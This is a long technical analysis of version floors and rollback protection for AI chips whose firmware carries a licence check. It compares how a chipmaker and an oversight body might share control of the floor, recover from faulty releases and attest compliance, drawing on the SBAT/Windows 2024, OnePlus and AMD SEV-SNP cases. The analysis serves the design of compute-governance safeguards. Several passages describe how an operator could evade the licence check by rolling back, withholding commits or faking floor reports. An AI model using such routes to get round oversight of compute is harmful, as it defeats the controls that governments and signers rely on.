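The chipmaker wants a floor of 5, because some customers still use release 5. The oversight body wants 7, because of the flawed licence check. Each sends the chips a signed order with its number. A chip can use a rule to turn *a*, the chipmaker's number, and *b*, the oversight body's number, into *f*, the floor it enforces. Or it can ignore such orders and take the floor only from the releases, which both parties sign.

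| Rule | Floor | Releases that start | Who alone can keep the floor low | Who alone can stop every chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaker alone: *f* = *a* | 5 | 5 to 8 | Chipmaker | Chipmaker |
| Oversight body alone: *f* = *b* | 7 | 7 and 8 | Oversight body | Oversight body |
| Either one: *f* = max(*a*, *b*) | 7 | 7 and 8 | Neither | Either |
| Both together: *f* = min(*a*, *b*) | 5 | 5 to 8 | Either | Neither |
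| Written into each release | 5, until the chip starts a release that requests 7 | 5 to 8, then 7 and 8 | Either | Neither |

One argument for letting the chipmaker set the floor is that it knows the firmware best, since it wrote most of the code and receives the crash reports. It would also lose customers if it set a floor that left their servers unusable. But it has little reason to raise the floor to enforce somebody else's rules. Xiaomi, Oppo and Vivo never raised one in the phone firmware that Busch and colleagues examined, even though doing so would have protected their own customers. A government could also order a chipmaker in its jurisdiction to use the floor to disable chips it had sold abroad.

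The oversight body has the strongest reason to raise the floor, since a broken licence check harms the agreement and may suit the operator. But it runs no data centers, so it would depend on others to learn that release 7 crashes on some servers. A mistaken order would affect every chip of that model in every member state.

Under the higher-of-two rule, neither party can keep allowing a release that the other considers dangerous. A chipmaker that finds a security hole in release 7 could raise its minimum version to 8 the same day, without waiting for a committee of governments to meet. Either party can also raise the floor on Nvidia's car computers, which add the two parties' fuses together.

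Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, discuss a design in which firmware expires unless every major state signs its replacement. They note that some people might welcome this veto, because AI development would continue only with all those states' consent. The objection is that a single mistake, stolen key or hostile government would be enough to stop all the chips.

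The lower-of-two rule removes that danger, and chips would keep running through a political dispute. Its weakness is that the party more tolerant of old firmware always sets the floor. If the chipmaker's minimum is 5 and the other signer's is 7, the chipmaker can keep release 6 in use by leaving its minimum unchanged. Aarne and Petrie make a similar point about rules that need every state's approval, where the most risk-tolerant state determines how much risk the whole system accepts.

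Writing the floor into each release also lets either party refuse an increase, but refusing can block the release. Under the lower-of-two rule, the chipmaker could get new releases signed every month without ever raising its number. If the floor is in the release, the oversight body can decline to sign release 8 unless it carries a floor of 7, so the chipmaker has to accept that floor to get release 8 to its customers. This rule also suits existing hardware best, because Caliptra takes its floors only from signed firmware. The drawback is that refusing to sign also delays fixes.

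### Raising the floor to 9

Release 8 is the newest, and the oversight body now raises its number from 7 to 9. Under the higher-of-two rule, every chip that receives the order has a floor of 9. Chips already running keep running, because the boot ROM compares versions at startup. When a chip restarts, the ROM rejects release 8 and any backup copy, because both are below the floor. Ordinary crashes and maintenance would therefore shut down the data center one server at a time.

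Once one party raises the floor to 9, nobody can lower it, because it is stored in eFuses. The chips then need a release numbered 9 or higher. That release could be release 8 with only the number changed, but both parties would have to sign it. The party that raised the floor could therefore demand concessions before signing.

If the oversight body alone sets the floor, the chips stop. If the chipmaker alone sets it, or if the lower of the two signers' numbers counts, the floor stays at 5 and the chips keep running. If the floor is set in the release itself, release 8 can't be used to raise it to 9, at least under Caliptra's rule that a requested floor can't exceed the release's own number.

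Software developers sometimes raise a floor this far on purpose. Debian's *SBAT.md*, the design document for a version floor on PCs, recommends it for products that no longer get security fixes. The vendor raises the product's minimum past the highest number in any copy it has signed, and PCs that enforce the floor will no longer start the product. This is a reasonable way to retire abandoned software on a PC, whose owner can turn off the check if necessary, but the operator of a governed AI chip would not be able to turn it off.

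### The Windows update of August 2024

An accident with the same PC floor showed what can happen when any of several parties can raise a shared floor. Most PCs check the signature of the first program they load. On Linux distributions such as Ubuntu and Debian, that is usually a small program called shim, which checks the next one, often a bootloader called GRUB.

PCs used to block flawed boot programs by storing a list of their hashes. In 2020, blocking the programs affected by a flaw called BootHole added 150 hashes and three certificates to the list, which took up about 10 of the 32 kilobytes that a typical PC has for it. Linux developers and Microsoft then designed a version floor called Secure Boot Advanced Targeting, or SBAT. Each boot program carries a number that rises after a security fix, and the PC stores the lowest number it will accept for each kind of program.

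On 13 August 2024 Microsoft (2024) released a Windows update that raised the minimum, to keep attackers from using old versions of shim. Microsoft meant the update to skip any PC that also had Linux installed, but its detection missed some unusual setups. Linux then failed to start on those PCs, with the message "Something has gone seriously wrong". One person reported on Debian's mailing list (2024) that this had happened to an HP laptop running a fully updated Debian 12. The owner chose between Windows and Linux in the PC's own startup menu instead of GRUB, and suspected that this was why Windows had not detected Linux.

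The new minimum was also higher than some distributors' newest releases. According to Ubuntu's *SBAT self-check failed* (2024), the update blocked every shim older than version 15.8. An installed copy of Ubuntu 24.04 already had 15.8, but the official installer still used 15.7, and its replacement wasn't due until 29 August. Until then, anyone with an updated Windows PC had to turn off the signature check to use the installer. This is the same situation as setting the floor at 9 when the newest release is 8. A university employee replied to Ubuntu's notice, saying that staff were due to install Ubuntu on new students' laptops on 28 August, one day before the replacement installer was due.

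Matthew Garrett, who wrote the first prototype of shim, argued on the blog mjg59 that Microsoft should have tested its detection better and that the distributors should have replaced boot programs they knew were flawed. Garrett says the blocked program was GRUB, but Microsoft and Ubuntu say it was shim. Shim also appears in the error message, so they are probably right for most of these PCs.

Linux distributors had also been raising the version floor for one another. Shim 15.7, which several of them adopted from November 2022, blocked the installers for Ubuntu 22.04.1 and its competitor Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9.0, according to Ubuntu's *SBAT Revocations*. In July 2024 a new Debian shim required version 4 and blocked some of Debian's own test systems, which still had version 3. Shim's maintainer at Debian (2024) replied that this would happen from time to time, because the purpose was to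 block insecure versions. Another contributor to Debian's discussion (2024) warned that every distribution adopting shim 15.8 would block Debian's current installers, and that Debian's replacement was six to eight weeks away. Debian released the replacement on 31 August and warned in its announcement of version 12.7 (2024) that it might stop other operating systems on the same PC.

PC owners could recover because the minimum version is stored in rewritable memory. They turned off the signature check, installed a newer shim, restarted so that the shim would reset the minimum, and turned the check back on. Langasek (2024), in *Secure Boot broken after SBAT blacklist update on Windows 2024-08 patchday*, noted that this was safer than leaving the check off, and marked the problem as fixed in Ubuntu on 18 September. On an AI chip that stores its floor in eFuses, the floor could not be reset, and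 an operator who could turn off the signature check could also remove the licence check.

Microsoft dropped the new minimum from its September 2024 update. People whose PCs ran only Windows could still apply it by changing a setting, but presumably few did. Microsoft's *May 13, 2025—KB5058405* (2025) describes an update that improved the detection of Linux. heise online's *Microsoft solves dual-boot problems with Windows and Linux* reported that this should solve the problem, which had begun nine months earlier. An oversight body that once stopped chips by accident might become equally reluctant to raise the floor again.

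### Limiting how far the floor can rise

A cap on the version floor can prevent a signer from stopping chips while still letting it block old releases. Caliptra's limit on requested floors is a simple cap. It guarantees that at least one signed release will pass the version check, but not that the release works, and the main floors rise before anyone can find out whether it does.

Nvidia's car computers use a stricter cap, the lower of their two firmware copies' version numbers. Caliptra also has a fuse field that sets the highest version number the main manifest may carry. This kind of fixed ceiling could stop someone from using up the whole counter with one very high number, but it wouldn't stop an increase from 8 to 9 unless the factory had set the ceiling at 8.

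For a chip with two signers, a better cap is the number of the release that the chip is running, provided both have signed it. If *r* is the requested floor and *c* is the number of the running release, then:

new *f* = max(*f*, min(*r*, *c*))

The chip sets its floor to the lower of the requested number and the running release's number, unless the floor is already higher. The table shows three chips that start with a floor of 5.

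| Release the chip is running | Requested floor | New floor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 9 | 8 | The chip can still start release 8 |
| 7, because release 8 fails on this server | 8 | 7 | The chip can still start release 7 |
| 6 | 7 | 6 | The chip can still start release 6, with its flaw |

A looser cap would let the floor rise to the newest release that both parties had signed, even if the chip wasn't running it. In the second row, that would give the server a floor of 8 and leave it with no working firmware.

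The third row shows the drawback of the cap. An operator who never installs release 7 keeps the flawed licence check, and neither signer can fix this by raising the floor. The signers would need another way to get that chip updated, such as licences that specify a minimum version.

The cap makes the higher-of-two rule much safer. The oversight body can block release 6 on every chip that is running release 7 or 8, even if the chipmaker objects. Neither party can stop a working chip, and neither can a thief who steals one party's key for floor orders. Like the signature checks, the code that enforces the cap should be in the boot ROM or in firmware that both parties sign.

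A release may still start normally and fail an hour later under a heavy load. If a signer raises the floor during that hour, the operator can't go back to the previous release. The chip could require a release to run for a set number of days before it counts towards the cap. For PCs, a commenter on Garrett's post suggested having two minimum versions, one that triggers a warning and one that the PC enforces. On AI chips, a warning level of 8 and an enforced floor of 7 would give operators time to report problems with release 8 before a signer raised the enforced floor to 8.

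The capped rule needs new hardware or new boot code, because the chip has to accept orders setting the floor from two parties and compare them. On chips built like Caliptra, the realistic choice is to write the floor into each release. The oversight body would then have to negotiate the floor every time it signs.

### Separate counters for policy code and other fixes

The two parties might argue less if they had separate version floors, because the oversight body cares about flaws in the licence check, and many of the chipmaker's fixes are unrelated to that check.

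SBAT already separates numbers in this way. Each copy of GRUB carries a global number for code that everyone shares, and it can carry a second number for one vendor's version. Debian's *SBAT.md* works through the case of an invented company, Vendor C:

1. Researchers find a flaw in the shared code. Every vendor fixes it and raises the global number from 3 to 4, and PCs then require at least 4.
2. Vendor C makes a mistake while merging the fix and creates a new flaw in its own version. It corrects this and raises its own number from 1 to 2. PCs now require a 2 from Vendor C, while other vendors don't have to release anything.
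3. Researchers find another flaw in the shared code, and the global minimum rises to 5. PCs can drop the separate minimum for Vendor C, because all its flawed copies have a global number of 4.

With only a global number, every vendor would have had to publish a new version because of Vendor C's mistake. The scheme can be even more specific. A 2026 slide, *SBAT example*, shows a copy of Debian's GRUB with four such numbers: one for the shared code, one for Debian's version, one for Debian 14 and one for a patch from Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu.

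A governed AI chip could have a policy number and a fix number in each release, with a separate floor for each. The oversight body would set the policy floor and the chipmaker would set the fix floor. Here are the four dual-signed releases with two numbers each:

| Release | Policy number | Fix number | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 1 | First licence check |
| 6 | 1 | 2 | Chipmaker fixes a hole elsewhere in the firmware |
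| 7 | 2 | 2 | Corrected licence check |
| 8 | 2 | 3 | Chipmaker fixes another hole |

The chip starts a release only if both numbers are high enough. A policy floor of 2 blocks releases 5 and 6, and the chipmaker can't prevent it. The chipmaker can then decide for itself whether operators may go back from release 8 to release 7.

Both floors still need a cap, and checking each number separately isn't enough. For example, the signers might publish a release 9 for the servers on which release 8 fails, with a new policy number of 3 but the older fix number of 2. If the oversight body then raised the policy floor to 3 and the chipmaker raised the fix floor to 3, release 8 would be below the policy floor and release 9 would be below the fix floor. No release would start, even though neither floor exceeded a number that both parties had signed. Capping both floors at the numbers of the running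 release prevents this.

The main objection to separate counters is that many flaws aren't clearly either party's responsibility. For example, a bug in the firmware that manages the chip's memory might let an operator overwrite the licence meter. The chipmaker could describe it as an ordinary bug and raise only the fix number. The signers would do better to raise the policy number for any flaw that could defeat the licence check, wherever in the firmware it is. The oversight body could insist on this before signing, if it understood the bug.

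Separate counters also use more fuses. A second version floor as large as Caliptra's main one would need another 384. CHIPS Alliance allows several components to share one set of fuses if they always update together, which saves space but gives them all the same floor.

Keeping both numbers in one signed release also matters. If the policy code were a separate file with its own floor, an operator could combine the latest policy code with much older firmware from the chipmaker. Both files might pass their checks even though nobody had tested them together.

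### More than two signers

An international agreement might give each of *n* states a key and require signatures from *k* of them. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes this scheme, but its pseudocode counts signatures and never reads a version number.

The repair is to read the security version number from the signed file and reject the file if the number is below the floor. The approval procedure also does not specify who would set that floor.

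The same counting can set the version floor. Each of the *n* parties chooses a version number, and the chip enforces the *k*-th highest, which is the highest floor that at least *k* parties support. The table assumes that five states chose 5, 6, 7, 7 and 9, and that release 8 is the newest.

| States needed to raise the floor | Floor | Releases that start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | None |
| 2 | 7 | 7 and 8 |
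| 3 | 7 | 7 and 8 |
| 4 | 6 | 6 to 8 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 to 8 |

With two parties, the floor is the higher of their two choices if *k* = 1 and the lower if *k* = 2. With three or more parties, *k* can also be set between 1 and the number of parties, and then one extreme choice no longer decides the outcome. In this example, if raising the floor takes two or three states, the state that chose 9 can't stop the chips alone, and the state that chose 5 can't keep release 6 usable alone.

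Raising the floor can require fewer votes than approving a release. Petrie and Aarne suggest different thresholds for different kinds of update. But the two thresholds interact. If *k* of *n* states must sign each release, then *n* − *k* + 1 states can block one by refusing. (Aarne and Petrie give *n* − *k*, which is one too few.) With five states and a threshold of four, any two can block a release. If two states could also raise the floor, they could raise it to 9 and refuse to sign release 9, and no chip could restart until the others gave in.

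Requiring four states to raise the floor would prevent this, but then any two could block an increase and leave a flawed release allowed. Capping the floor at the release a chip is already running removes most of this dilemma. If raising the floor can't stop a working chip, the agreement can safely let a small number of states raise it.

States would probably not accept an ordinary majority vote. Aarne and Petrie warn that a majority could collude against one state, for instance by slowing down a type of chip that mainly that state uses. They therefore expect major states to insist on a veto, and their basic design requires every major state or bloc to sign each rule change. A version floor could do similar harm, because each chip model has its own firmware.

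That design also makes each release expire, perhaps after three months, and the chip then locks unless the operator installs a newer one. A disagreement over the next release could therefore shut down every chip, so Aarne and Petrie let some fraction of the states extend the current one. If one state's signature were enough, that state could approve a stricter release in public, secretly extend the old one, and keep using it in some of its data centers. Requiring a majority makes this harder, but if there are only three states, two of them could threaten the third by refusing to extend. Aarne and Petrie also suggest keeping each state's signing key in a secure device that numbers everything it signs, so that a state couldn't secretly approve two conflicting releases. They leave the details to further research.

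A fallback release that nobody can revoke would also make a shutdown less severe. In Petrie and Aarne's version, the chip would run more slowly under the fallback's rules but never stop completely. A chip whose floor was too high for every ordinary release could still do some work. But the fallback would be a permanent exception to the floor, so if it had a security hole, the signers couldn't fix it without the operators' cooperation. An operator who wanted to evade the rules would have a strong reason to look for such a hole.

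## How can chips recover from a faulty release without readmitting old firmware?

The best approach is probably to let a chip try a new release for a limited time before raising its minimum version, and to keep a fallback ready that both parties have already signed. Every method has drawbacks. As long as a chip can return to an older release after a fault, its operator can also roll it back deliberately, because the boot ROM makes the same version comparison in both cases.

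The examples here again give each release a security version number equal to its release number.

### Release 8 fails on 300 chips

Suppose an operator installs release 8 on 10,000 chips and finds that 300 of them crash under heavy load.

If the floor is 7, the operator reinstalls release 7 on those 300 chips and has them working the same day, without anyone having to sign anything. The other 9,700 chips could go back to release 7 too, but that does no harm while release 7 has no known flaw.

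Two months later, a researcher finds a way to bypass the licence check in release 7. Release 8 happens to block the bypass, but the operator can now load release 7 on any of the 10,000 chips and compute without a licence. Raising the minimum version to 8 would prevent this on the 9,700 healthy chips. The other 300 have to keep running release 7 or shut down until a replacement arrives.

If the floor is already 8 when the crashes begin, release 7 won't start on any chip. The 300 can run only the release that crashes, so they stay out of service until both parties sign another release numbered 8 or higher. A chip built like Caliptra would always have this problem, because its main floor rises as soon as the chip starts a release.

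Allowing chips to return to the old release would also let an operator install the new one, show it to an inspector and then switch back. AMD has a design for its server processors that addresses this problem.

### AMD's provisional updates

AMD's EPYC processors contain a small security processor with its own firmware. One of the security processor's functions is to protect a customer's virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares a server with others, from the cloud company that owns the server. The cloud company runs the hypervisor, the program that manages the virtual machines, and can use it to replace the security processor's firmware while the virtual machines are running.

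AMD's *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025) describes how the hypervisor can make such an update provisional. The firmware keeps track of a current version, which is running, and a committed version, which is the oldest one it will accept. If the two are equal, the update is final. If the committed version is lower, the hypervisor can still undo the update. AMD's example is a server that moves from version 1.51.1 to 1.51.21:

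| Step | Current version | Committed version | What the hypervisor can install next |
|---|---|---|---|
| The server starts | 1.51.1 | 1.51.1 | A newer version |
| The hypervisor installs 1.51.21 provisionally | 1.51.21 | 1.51.1 | Only 1.51.1 |
| Either it commits | 1.51.21 | 1.51.21 | A newer version |
| Or it goes back | 1.51.1 | 1.51.1 | A newer version |

While 1.51.21 is provisional, the hypervisor can commit it or return to 1.51.1, and the firmware rejects every other version. On a governed chip with release 7 committed and release 8 provisional, the operator could go back to release 7 but not to release 6. A hypervisor can also skip the provisional stage by installing and committing a release with one command.

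If the new firmware detects that it can't run safely, it tries to return to the committed version automatically. If that fails, AMD recommends restarting the server. Some older firmware can't return automatically, so the hypervisor has to reinstall the committed version. Automatic return helps only with faults the firmware can detect, so an operator whose chips crash under load would probably have to restore the committed version manually.

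A chip can also go back only if the older firmware can read the data left by the newer firmware. Incompatible data may be why Nvidia doesn't support some downgrades on its Hopper boards. AMD guarantees that the committed version can always use a virtual machine's records again after the provisional version has converted them. A governed chip would need the same guarantee for its record of used licences. If the chip instead restored a saved copy of that record, an operator could use a licence, return to the older firmware and use the same licence again.

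Provisional firmware runs as committed firmware does, except for the key that signs its attestation reports. The chip computes this key from its own secret and the security version numbers of its firmware, so each security version level has a different key. During a trial, the chip never uses a key for a level above the committed one. If 1.51.21 has a higher security version number than 1.51.1, a server trying out 1.51.21 still signs its reports with the key for 1.51.1. The report lists both the current and the committed version, so whoever receives it can tell that the update is provisional.

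Suppose 1.51.1 has a security hole, and a customer will send data only to servers with the fix. Without the limit on keys, the cloud company could install the fixed version, 1.51.21, let the customer check the report, receive the data, and return to 1.51.1 without interrupting the customer's virtual machine. The limit prevents this, so a signature from the new key shows that the server can't go back.

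AMD's specification isn't entirely consistent about this, because another passage says the level used for signing starts at the current version. An oversight body that borrowed the design should require the stricter rule and test that chips follow it.

### Who should commit?

AMD lets the operator decide when to commit new firmware. The Linux kernel documentation's *The Definitive SEV Guest API Documentation* lists the commit among the hypervisor's commands, and the operator runs the hypervisor. This is sensible for a cloud company, which knows best whether its servers are working. Its customers can also refuse to send data to a server that hasn't committed the new firmware.

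The operator of a governed chip might prefer never to commit. AMD requires a commit before the next upgrade, but an operator can avoid this by first returning to the committed release. A chip with release 6 committed could try release 7, return to release 6, try release 8, and return again. This would keep the flawed licence check available indefinitely. Each AMD release also specifies the oldest version it can replace while virtual machines are running, but the operator could shut the virtual machines down before updating.

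The signers could instead commit by sending chips a signed order. But they don't run the data centers, and an order that arrived before the crashes began would leave the 300 chips unable to return to the old release. Requiring both parties to sign the order would make a hasty commit less likely, but either party could then keep the old release usable by refusing to sign.

A chip could also commit automatically at the end of a trial period. The licence check already counts clock cycles, so the firmware could measure the trial in cycles. Two weeks at 1.7 billion cycles a second is about 2 × 10^15 cycles. Time spent switched off would not count towards the trial, which is useful because faults mostly show up when chips are working. The count would have to survive restarts and reinstallation, or an operator could restart the chip every day and never finish the trial.

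An automatic commit seems best for most releases. The operator could still commit early, and the two signers could jointly extend the trial while investigating a fault. If either signer refused an extension, healthy chips would commit to a release that works on them, and failing chips would probably have already reverted to the previous release.

The deadline doesn't apply to a chip that returns to the old firmware on the last day, because that firmware has no trial to finish. The oversight body could give such chips only short licences, to give operators a reason to try updating again. But this works only if the old release has a sound licence check. If the new release repairs that check, an operator who goes back no longer needs licences, so the signers shouldn't allow a return to the old code.

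### A floor one release behind

A chip without a trial mode can get a similar effect if the requested floor in each release is the previous release's number. Release 8 would have a requested floor of 7, and release 9 a requested floor of 8. CHIPS Alliance mentions staged rollouts as a reason to let a release's floor differ from its own number, although Caliptra allows this only for the optional component floors.

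A chip running release 8 could then go back to release 7 until it started running release 9. If a new release came out every three months, operators would have about three months to discover faults, and release 7 would stay usable for at least that long. The signers set this interval when they sign release 8, so the operator has no commit command to withhold. But the operator can extend the interval by waiting to run release 9.

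If somebody found a serious hole in release 7 after one month, the signers could sign release 8's code again as release 9, with a requested floor of 8, instead of waiting for new code. Operators could install release 9 on the 9,700 healthy chips without changing how they work. Operators would have to keep it off the other 300, where it would crash as release 8 did and block the return to release 7.

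### Two stored copies

Nvidia's DRIVE computers keep two copies of their firmware and raise the floor only to the lower of the two numbers. An equipment maker can therefore try a release by updating one copy at a time:

| Step | Copy A | Copy B | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Install release 8 in copy A | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| If release 8 works, install it in copy B too and restart | 8 | 8 | 8 |
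| If release 8 fails, put release 7 back in copy A | 7 | 7 | 7 |

Recovery can be quick because the old release is already in the computer's storage. When Nvidia's early boot software finds that a component is too old, the computer either switches to the other copy or enters a recovery mode, depending on its settings. A release that passes the version check but crashes later would need a different trigger for recovery. Many devices have a watchdog timer that restarts them when the firmware stops responding.

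When a chip stores two copies of its firmware, updating the second copy commits the chip to the new release, and the operator controls that update. One of DRIVE's status messages means that the backup copy's number still matches the fuses. An oversight body could use a similar message to find chips with an old backup, but the chip would have to sign it, because DRIVE passes its message to the operating system, where an operator could alter it.

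Keeping two copies of the firmware doesn't help an operator who updates both on the same day. The 300 failing chips would then have the crashing release in both copies and a minimum version of 8.

### A fallback signed in advance

Before publishing release 8, the two parties could sign release 7's code again with the number 8. A chip with a floor of 8 would run this second file, 8F, but not the original release 7. An operator whose chips crashed on release 8 could install 8F the same day without asking anyone. Chips would reject both release 8 and 8F once release 9 raised the floor to 9, whereas the fallback that Petrie and Aarne suggested could not be revoked.

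The main advantage is that both parties sign 8F before anything has gone wrong, so neither can demand something in return for signing. But 8F has all of release 7's flaws. If release 8 repairs the licence check, 8F needs the same repair, and the parties have to test the combination because nobody has run it before. If the repair causes the crashes, 8F will crash too.

A more cautious fallback could start the chip, report its state and accept new firmware, but leave the main computing circuits off. Nobody would gain anything by downgrading to it, so the signers could safely leave it valid for years. It would allow recovery of a chip whose faulty firmware can't install an update. The 300 chips still couldn't run their normal workloads on it, so operators would need corrected firmware soon.

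Operators should probably have the full fallback from the start. Keeping it with the signers would delay recovery and let them argue about whether a fault was serious enough to hand it over. If the fallback enforces the same rules as release 8, loading it unnecessarily does little harm.

### Reissuing release 7 as release 9

If the floor is 8 and nobody has prepared a fallback, the parties have to make one after the fault appears:

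1. The operator reports the crashes, and the chipmaker reproduces them.
2. The chipmaker changes the number in release 7's code to 9 and signs the result as release 9.
3. The oversight body confirms that nothing else has changed and adds its signature.
4. The operator installs release 9 on the 300 chips.

If a chip always raises its floor to the number of the release it is running, the floor then rises to 9, so the chip can't go back to release 8 either. It also loses release 8's fixes until release 10 restores them without the crash. The signers could instead number the reissue 8. It would still pass the floor and use one less step of the fuse counter, and operators could switch between it and the original release 8.

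The second signature stops the chipmaker from reissuing old code on its own, but it also makes recovery wait for both signers. If the chipmaker needs two days and the oversight body needs five more, an operator with 300 affected chips loses 300 × 7 = 2,100 chip-days of computing.

If either party refuses, the 300 chips stay out of service until it agrees. Its reason might be unrelated to the firmware. A chipmaker might refuse in order to get a weaker licence check, or a member state might refuse because most of the failing chips are in a rival's data centers. The refusing party may lose very little, because chips that run release 8 without trouble keep working.

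An agreement could require both parties to sign a reissue within three days if it changes only the version number of a release they have both approved before, unless one of them can point to a flaw in it. The deadline would help when committees are slow, but it wouldn't help much if a government had decided to break its promise, since the chips can't start without its signature. A fallback signed in advance avoids this problem because it doesn't need a new signature.

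### OnePlus phones that couldn't go back

In January 2026, some OnePlus phones reportedly became unusable after their owners tried to install older software. Android Authority's *New OnePlus updates can permanently lock your phone's software future* (2026) described updates that burned a fuse in the phone, after which installing older software could disable it completely. The affected models included the OnePlus 13 and 15. The usual repair tools reportedly didn't work on disabled phones, so their owners would need a new motherboard. OnePlus had also reportedly withdrawn its official downgrade files for the OnePlus 13.

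Android Central's *OnePlus will brick your phone if you rollback* traces the story to a thread on the XDA developer forum, so the technical details and the number of ruined phones are uncertain. But OnePlus soon confirmed that it had blocked downgrades. According to Android Authority's *Here's why OnePlus bricked your phone when you tried downgrading it* (2026), the company said it had "temporarily paused" them to strengthen security and would restore them in its next routine update. Owners of unusable phones had to contact customer support. Sattelberg's *OnePlus says its anti-rollback measures are only temporary, downgrades returning soon* notes that OnePlus didn't explain what prompted the change.

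A company can't undo a burned fuse. If the reports about the fuse are right, OnePlus could restore downgrades only by re-signing the old software with a higher security version number, as in the reissue of release 7, and owners couldn't do this themselves. A commentary in Android Authority described downgrading as owners' safety net against updates that drain the battery or come with a bad graphics driver.

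Six months later, Jonnalagadda (2026) reported in *It's official* that OnePlus was leaving the United States and Europe and winding down OxygenOS, its software for phones outside China. Anyone still waiting for a reissued version of OxygenOS was then relying on a company that was abandoning the software. An AI chip whose firmware needs two signatures would rely on both organisations to keep operating and signing for as long as the chip is in use.

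### Microsoft's slow revocation

Microsoft, by contrast, has left old Windows software usable for years to avoid leaving PCs unable to start. This exposed them to BlackLotus, malware that replaces a PC's boot manager, the program that starts Windows, with an older one that has a valid signature and a known flaw. In May 2023 Microsoft released an optional fix that blocked flawed boot managers by version number. Ogbuanya (2024), in *Revoking vulnerable Windows boot managers*, explains that Microsoft then found several ways round this protection. In April 2024 Microsoft introduced a broader fix, which revokes the 2011 certificate that PCs use to check all the earlier boot managers.

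That certificate also covers the boot managers on recovery drives, installation drives and the servers that start PCs over a network. If an owner revoked it too early and Windows then failed, the recovery drive would fail as well. Microsoft's *How to manage the Windows Boot Manager revocations for Secure Boot changes* (2023) therefore sets out an order:

1. Make the PC trust a new certificate from 2023.
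2. Install a boot manager signed under the new certificate.
3. Update recovery drives and anything else that starts the PC.
4. Revoke the 2011 certificate.
5. Store a minimum security version number in the PC's firmware.

The new boot manager enforces that minimum itself. Boot managers from before 2024 don't check it, so the old certificate has to be revoked as well. Windows stops users from applying the fixes in the wrong order. Network startup is especially awkward because a company can't put the new boot manager on its server until every PC that boots from that server trusts the new certificate.

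Reformatting the disk doesn't undo the revocation. An owner whose PC won't start has to turn off the signature check, reset the PC's stored keys to their factory values, repair the startup files and turn the check back on. Microsoft blocks the fixes on some HP PCs until they have newer firmware. It also knows that some virtual machines running on VMware's software won't start after the change.

In March 2026 a Microsoft employee confirmed that Windows still didn't revoke the certificate automatically, because revocation affects recovery drives and network startup (Microsoft, 2026). In June the company still had no date for making revocation compulsory, and it promised at least six months' notice. Three years after the first fix, a PC whose owner had done nothing would therefore still start the flawed boot managers.

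This choice is defensible for PCs because BlackLotus needs administrator or physical access, and worried owners can apply the fix themselves. But an AI chip operator who wanted to avoid the rules would not choose to apply such a fix.

Microsoft's order of steps is still a good model. Before the minimum version rises to 8, data centers should replace release 7 in their backups, on their spare parts and on any server that supplies firmware to chips. Otherwise a technician could repair a board, load the usual recovery file and find that the chip won't start.

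Microsoft also recommends trying the fixes on one device of each type first. A small trial would have helped with release 8 too. If the release fails on 3% of chips at random, a trial of 100 chips has a 95% chance of including at least one that fails (1 − 0.97^100). If the fault affects only one model of server, the trial would have to include that model.

### Comparing the methods

The table assumes that release 7 was running before the update and that release 8 fails on 300 of the 10,000 chips.

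| Method | How long release 7's code stays usable | Chips stranded | New signatures needed to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor rises to 8 at once, then a reissue | Not at all until the reissue, then until the floor passes the reissue's number | 300, until both parties sign | Both |
| Provisional update, operator commits | As long as the operator likes | None, if the fault appears before the commit | None |
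| Provisional update, chip commits after two weeks | Two weeks, or longer on chips that go back | Only chips that first fail after two weeks | None during the trial, both afterwards |
| Floor one release behind | Until the chip starts release 9 | None, if the fault appears before then | None |
| Two stored copies | Until the operator updates the second copy | None, if the fault appears before then | None |
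| Fallback signed in advance | Until the floor passes 8 | None, if the fallback works | None |

The right choice depends on what an operator could do with the old release. If release 7 has a sound licence check, leaving it available for a few weeks adds almost no risk, and the signers should allow a long trial. But if release 8 fixes a flaw in the licence check, they should block release 7 immediately and supply a fallback that includes the fix.

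Without such a fallback, the signers would have to choose between stranding some chips and leaving the security hole open on all of them. Stranding 300 chips for a week would lose 2,100 chip-days of computing. Leaving the hole open for that week would allow up to 70,000 chip-days of unlicensed computing on the 10,000 chips. The signers could compensate an operator for the stranded chips, but they couldn't take back an AI model trained without a licence.

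## How can the signers get chips onto the new floor and check that they stay there?

The signers can ask each chip for signed proof that its floor has risen, and they can make the chip's permission to compute expire unless the operator updates. They probably need to do both. Publishing release 7 changes nothing on a chip that never loads it, so an operator who stays on release 6 keeps the old floor and the flawed licence check.

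Petrie suggests that governments could order owners to install new firmware. Where governments can't, installing the update could be a condition of keeping the warranty, or of easier export approval for future purchases. That might persuade a company that wants to buy more chips, but someone with smuggled chips has no warranty and expects no approvals.

Release numbers and security version numbers are again the same here, so a floor of 7 blocks releases 5 and 6.

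### Attesting the floor

Attestation could work in three steps:

1. The oversight body sends the operator a new random number.
2. The chip puts that number, its own identity and its firmware version into a report, and signs the report with a private key that stays inside the chip.
3. The body checks the signature and the random number. If the operator has sent an old report, the number will be wrong.

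A valid report listing version 7 shows that the chip was running release 7 when it signed the report, but not that the floor has risen. On a chip with a trial period or an old backup copy, the floor may still be 5.

| Chip | Running release | Floor | What the operator can do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 7 | Run release 7 or later |
| B | 7 | 5 | Restart the chip with release 5 or 6 |
| C | 6 | 5 | Keep running release 6 |

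If a chip's report gives only the running version, chips A and B look the same. Petrie therefore wants the report to include the value of the ratchet, his term for the floor, and suggests adding a field for it if there isn't one already.

A report of a chip's floor also stays true for longer than a report of its running version, which the operator can change at the next restart. Nobody can restore a burned fuse, so if a chip's floor is 7 in March, it will still be at least 7 in December, unless someone has tampered with the hardware or turned off rollback protection. The oversight body therefore needs only one genuine report from each chip every time the signers raise the floor.

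If replaceable firmware reads the fuses and writes the floor into the chip's report, an operator who exploits a flaw in release 6 might be able to make the chip report a floor of 7. The boot ROM should therefore record the floor before any replaceable firmware starts.

The oversight body also has to know that the key belongs to a real chip. In Petrie's proposal, the chipmaker keeps the list of chips' public keys. A dishonest chipmaker could add a made-up key and use it to sign false reports on an ordinary computer. The body could prevent this by recording each chip's public key at the factory, when it checks the fuses.

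### AMD's keys for each firmware version

AMD's server processors provide stronger evidence of their firmware version. According to enclaive, which sells confidential-computing software, AMD's earlier designs relied on the security processor to report its own version number. In the current design, SEV-SNP, the signing key depends on the version.

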